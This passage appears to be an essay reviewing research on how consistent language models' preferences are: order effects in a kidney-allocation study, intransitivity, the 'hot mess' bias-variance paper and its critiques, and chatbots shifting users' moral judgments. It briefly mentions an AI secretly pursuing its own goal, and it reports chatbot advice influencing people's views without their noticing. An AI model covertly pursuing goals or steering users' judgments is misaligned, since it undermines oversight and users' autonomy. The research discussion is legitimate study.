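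One could object that this compares a single model with a crowd, and that each person in the crowd may be just as firm. Dickerson and colleagues reply that developers deploy one model to answer many people, so the spread of its answers matters. This is a good reply, because a doctor who asks nine colleagues about a hard case will probably hear some disagreement, while one who asks the same model nine times may hear the same answer repeated and mistake that for certainty.

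Ordinary training alone could produce this firmness, because an optimizer can turn a modest majority among raters into a near-certain answer, as with the frank and tactful replies. The study did not test whether this was the cause.

The researchers tested whether training on more human decisions helps by fine-tuning four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. When flipping a coin was an option, the best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 45 per cent of people's decisions to 66 per cent, about as many as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The models also began to flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came where people had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where people had flipped a coin.

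Even firm answers sometimes changed with how the questions were presented. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking habits first in the main experiment, where they could see their earlier answers, but put age first when they answered each question afresh. When choosing between a young heavy drinker and an older light drinker in equal health, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked whichever one the prompt called Patient A. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the same preferences on all 14 original questions when the researchers removed its memory of earlier answers, shuffled the questions or swapped the patients' positions.

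### Do more capable models have fewer cycles?

Some writers expect capable systems to become coherent because incoherent ones can accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off (a money pump). *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found evidence of such a trend by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The larger models' choices had fewer cycles and fit a single utility function better.

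The kidney study is a reason not to treat such a ranking as a model's settled values. GPT-4o's choices followed one order of priorities when it could see its earlier answers and another when it couldn't. Each order might pass a test for cycles, so a ranking that fits the model's choices well in one format won't necessarily fit them in another.

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein gives a theoretical argument that cycles can never disappear completely. A language model selects the words most likely to follow a prompt, which is different from selecting the best action. Suppose a model gives claim A a 40 per cent chance of being true, claim B 40 per cent, and "A or B" 80 per cent. These probabilities are consistent, but if the model always gives the likelier answer, it will deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B".

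Something similar can happen with preferences. If a model assigns each of the three rankings in the Condorcet paradox an equal probability of being right, then in separate conversations it will rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, each with a probability of two-thirds.

Goldstein concludes that language models' preferences are guaranteed to be intransitive. That seems too strong as a prediction about any particular set of options. If a model gave one ranking of the options more than half of its probability and always chose the likelier answer, its choices among them would never form a cycle. Goldstein also accepts that a model may avoid intransitive preferences within a single conversation, where it can take its earlier answers into account.

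### The "hot mess" dispute

The opposite view, that smarter systems become less coherent, began with an informal survey. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had five scientists rank 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others rank them by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities the first group considered more intelligent. Sohl-Dickstein called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and they had to consider both how well a single goal explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermined itself. These criteria can conflict, because someone with many unrelated projects can pursue all of them well.

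Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the idea into something measurable. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the paper's authors, and the work came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0, and one whose mistakes cancel out on average scores 1.

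Their clearest finding is that variance made up a larger share of models' error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, but it also held among answers to the same question. When the researchers split each question's answers at the median length, the longer half had higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

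The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and slightly higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though the increase was noisy. In an artificial task, small models learned to imitate a procedure for finding the minimum of a function, and their bias fell faster than their variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

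A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's measure, the share of error due to variance, is not what people usually mean by incoherence. Suppose an older model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a newer one has 0.2 and 0.8. The newer model's answers vary less and its total error is a tenth as large, yet its error-incoherence is 80 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the older model. The measure also misses cyclic preferences, because a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on every trial has no variance.

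The post also argues that the results on balance count against the claim about size. Error-incoherence fell as model size increased on four of five groups of questions for Gemma3, another family of models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that some of the results could have an explanation unrelated to the models, so they don't establish the conclusion.

In a reply to the LessWrong post, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. Another defended the findings, arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce their models' errors but not to control how those errors divide into bias and variance. This researcher therefore thought the remaining errors were worth understanding, and said that a system secretly pursuing its own goal would appear biased.

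That defence is reasonable for the result about length, but it doesn't support a forecast about goals, because nearly all the tasks had a correct answer that the models were meant to give. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks involved no meaningful error in the training objective, and they worry that bias would dominate where the objective is wrong. A score that forces a ranking on people who don't have one may be such an objective. If so, the paper's reasoning implies that a more capable system trained on it would repeat the score's errors more reliably.

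Averaging many answers wouldn't reduce those errors. When the researchers tried it with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same.

### When users take the advice

People who supply judgments to an AI may already have taken advice from one. In a 2023 experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on dilemmas like the runaway boxcar. The advice still shifted people's moral judgments, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. Nokhiz and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that inconsistent models can do harm.

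This is a problem for anyone who later treats those judgments as evidence of what people value. How serious it is depends on whether the chatbot always gives the same advice. Suppose half of a chatbot's users would approve of diverting the boxcar, and one user in five adopts whatever the chatbot recommends. If it recommends each answer half the time at random, approval stays at 50 per cent, although some individuals change their minds. If it always recommends diverting, approval rises to 60 per cent. If a developer trains the next chatbot on these users' answers, and it gives the same advice with the same effect, approval rises to 68 per cent, and then to 74 per cent after another round. Approval rises even though nobody has learned anything new about the dilemma. These numbers are invented, and they hold only if the influence lasts.

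A consistent adviser could therefore distort later data more than an inconsistent one, because its influence doesn't cancel out. But inconsistent advice won't always cancel out either. If a chatbot's answer depends on wording, people who describe a case in terms of deaths may all get one recommendation, while people who describe it in terms of lives saved may all get another. The chatbot would then strengthen the framing effect that a learner is meant to remove.

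Users underestimate how much an AI influences them, so asking them about it would miss much of the effect. Developers could instead record whether people had consulted a chatbot about a case, and collect some judgments before showing them any advice.
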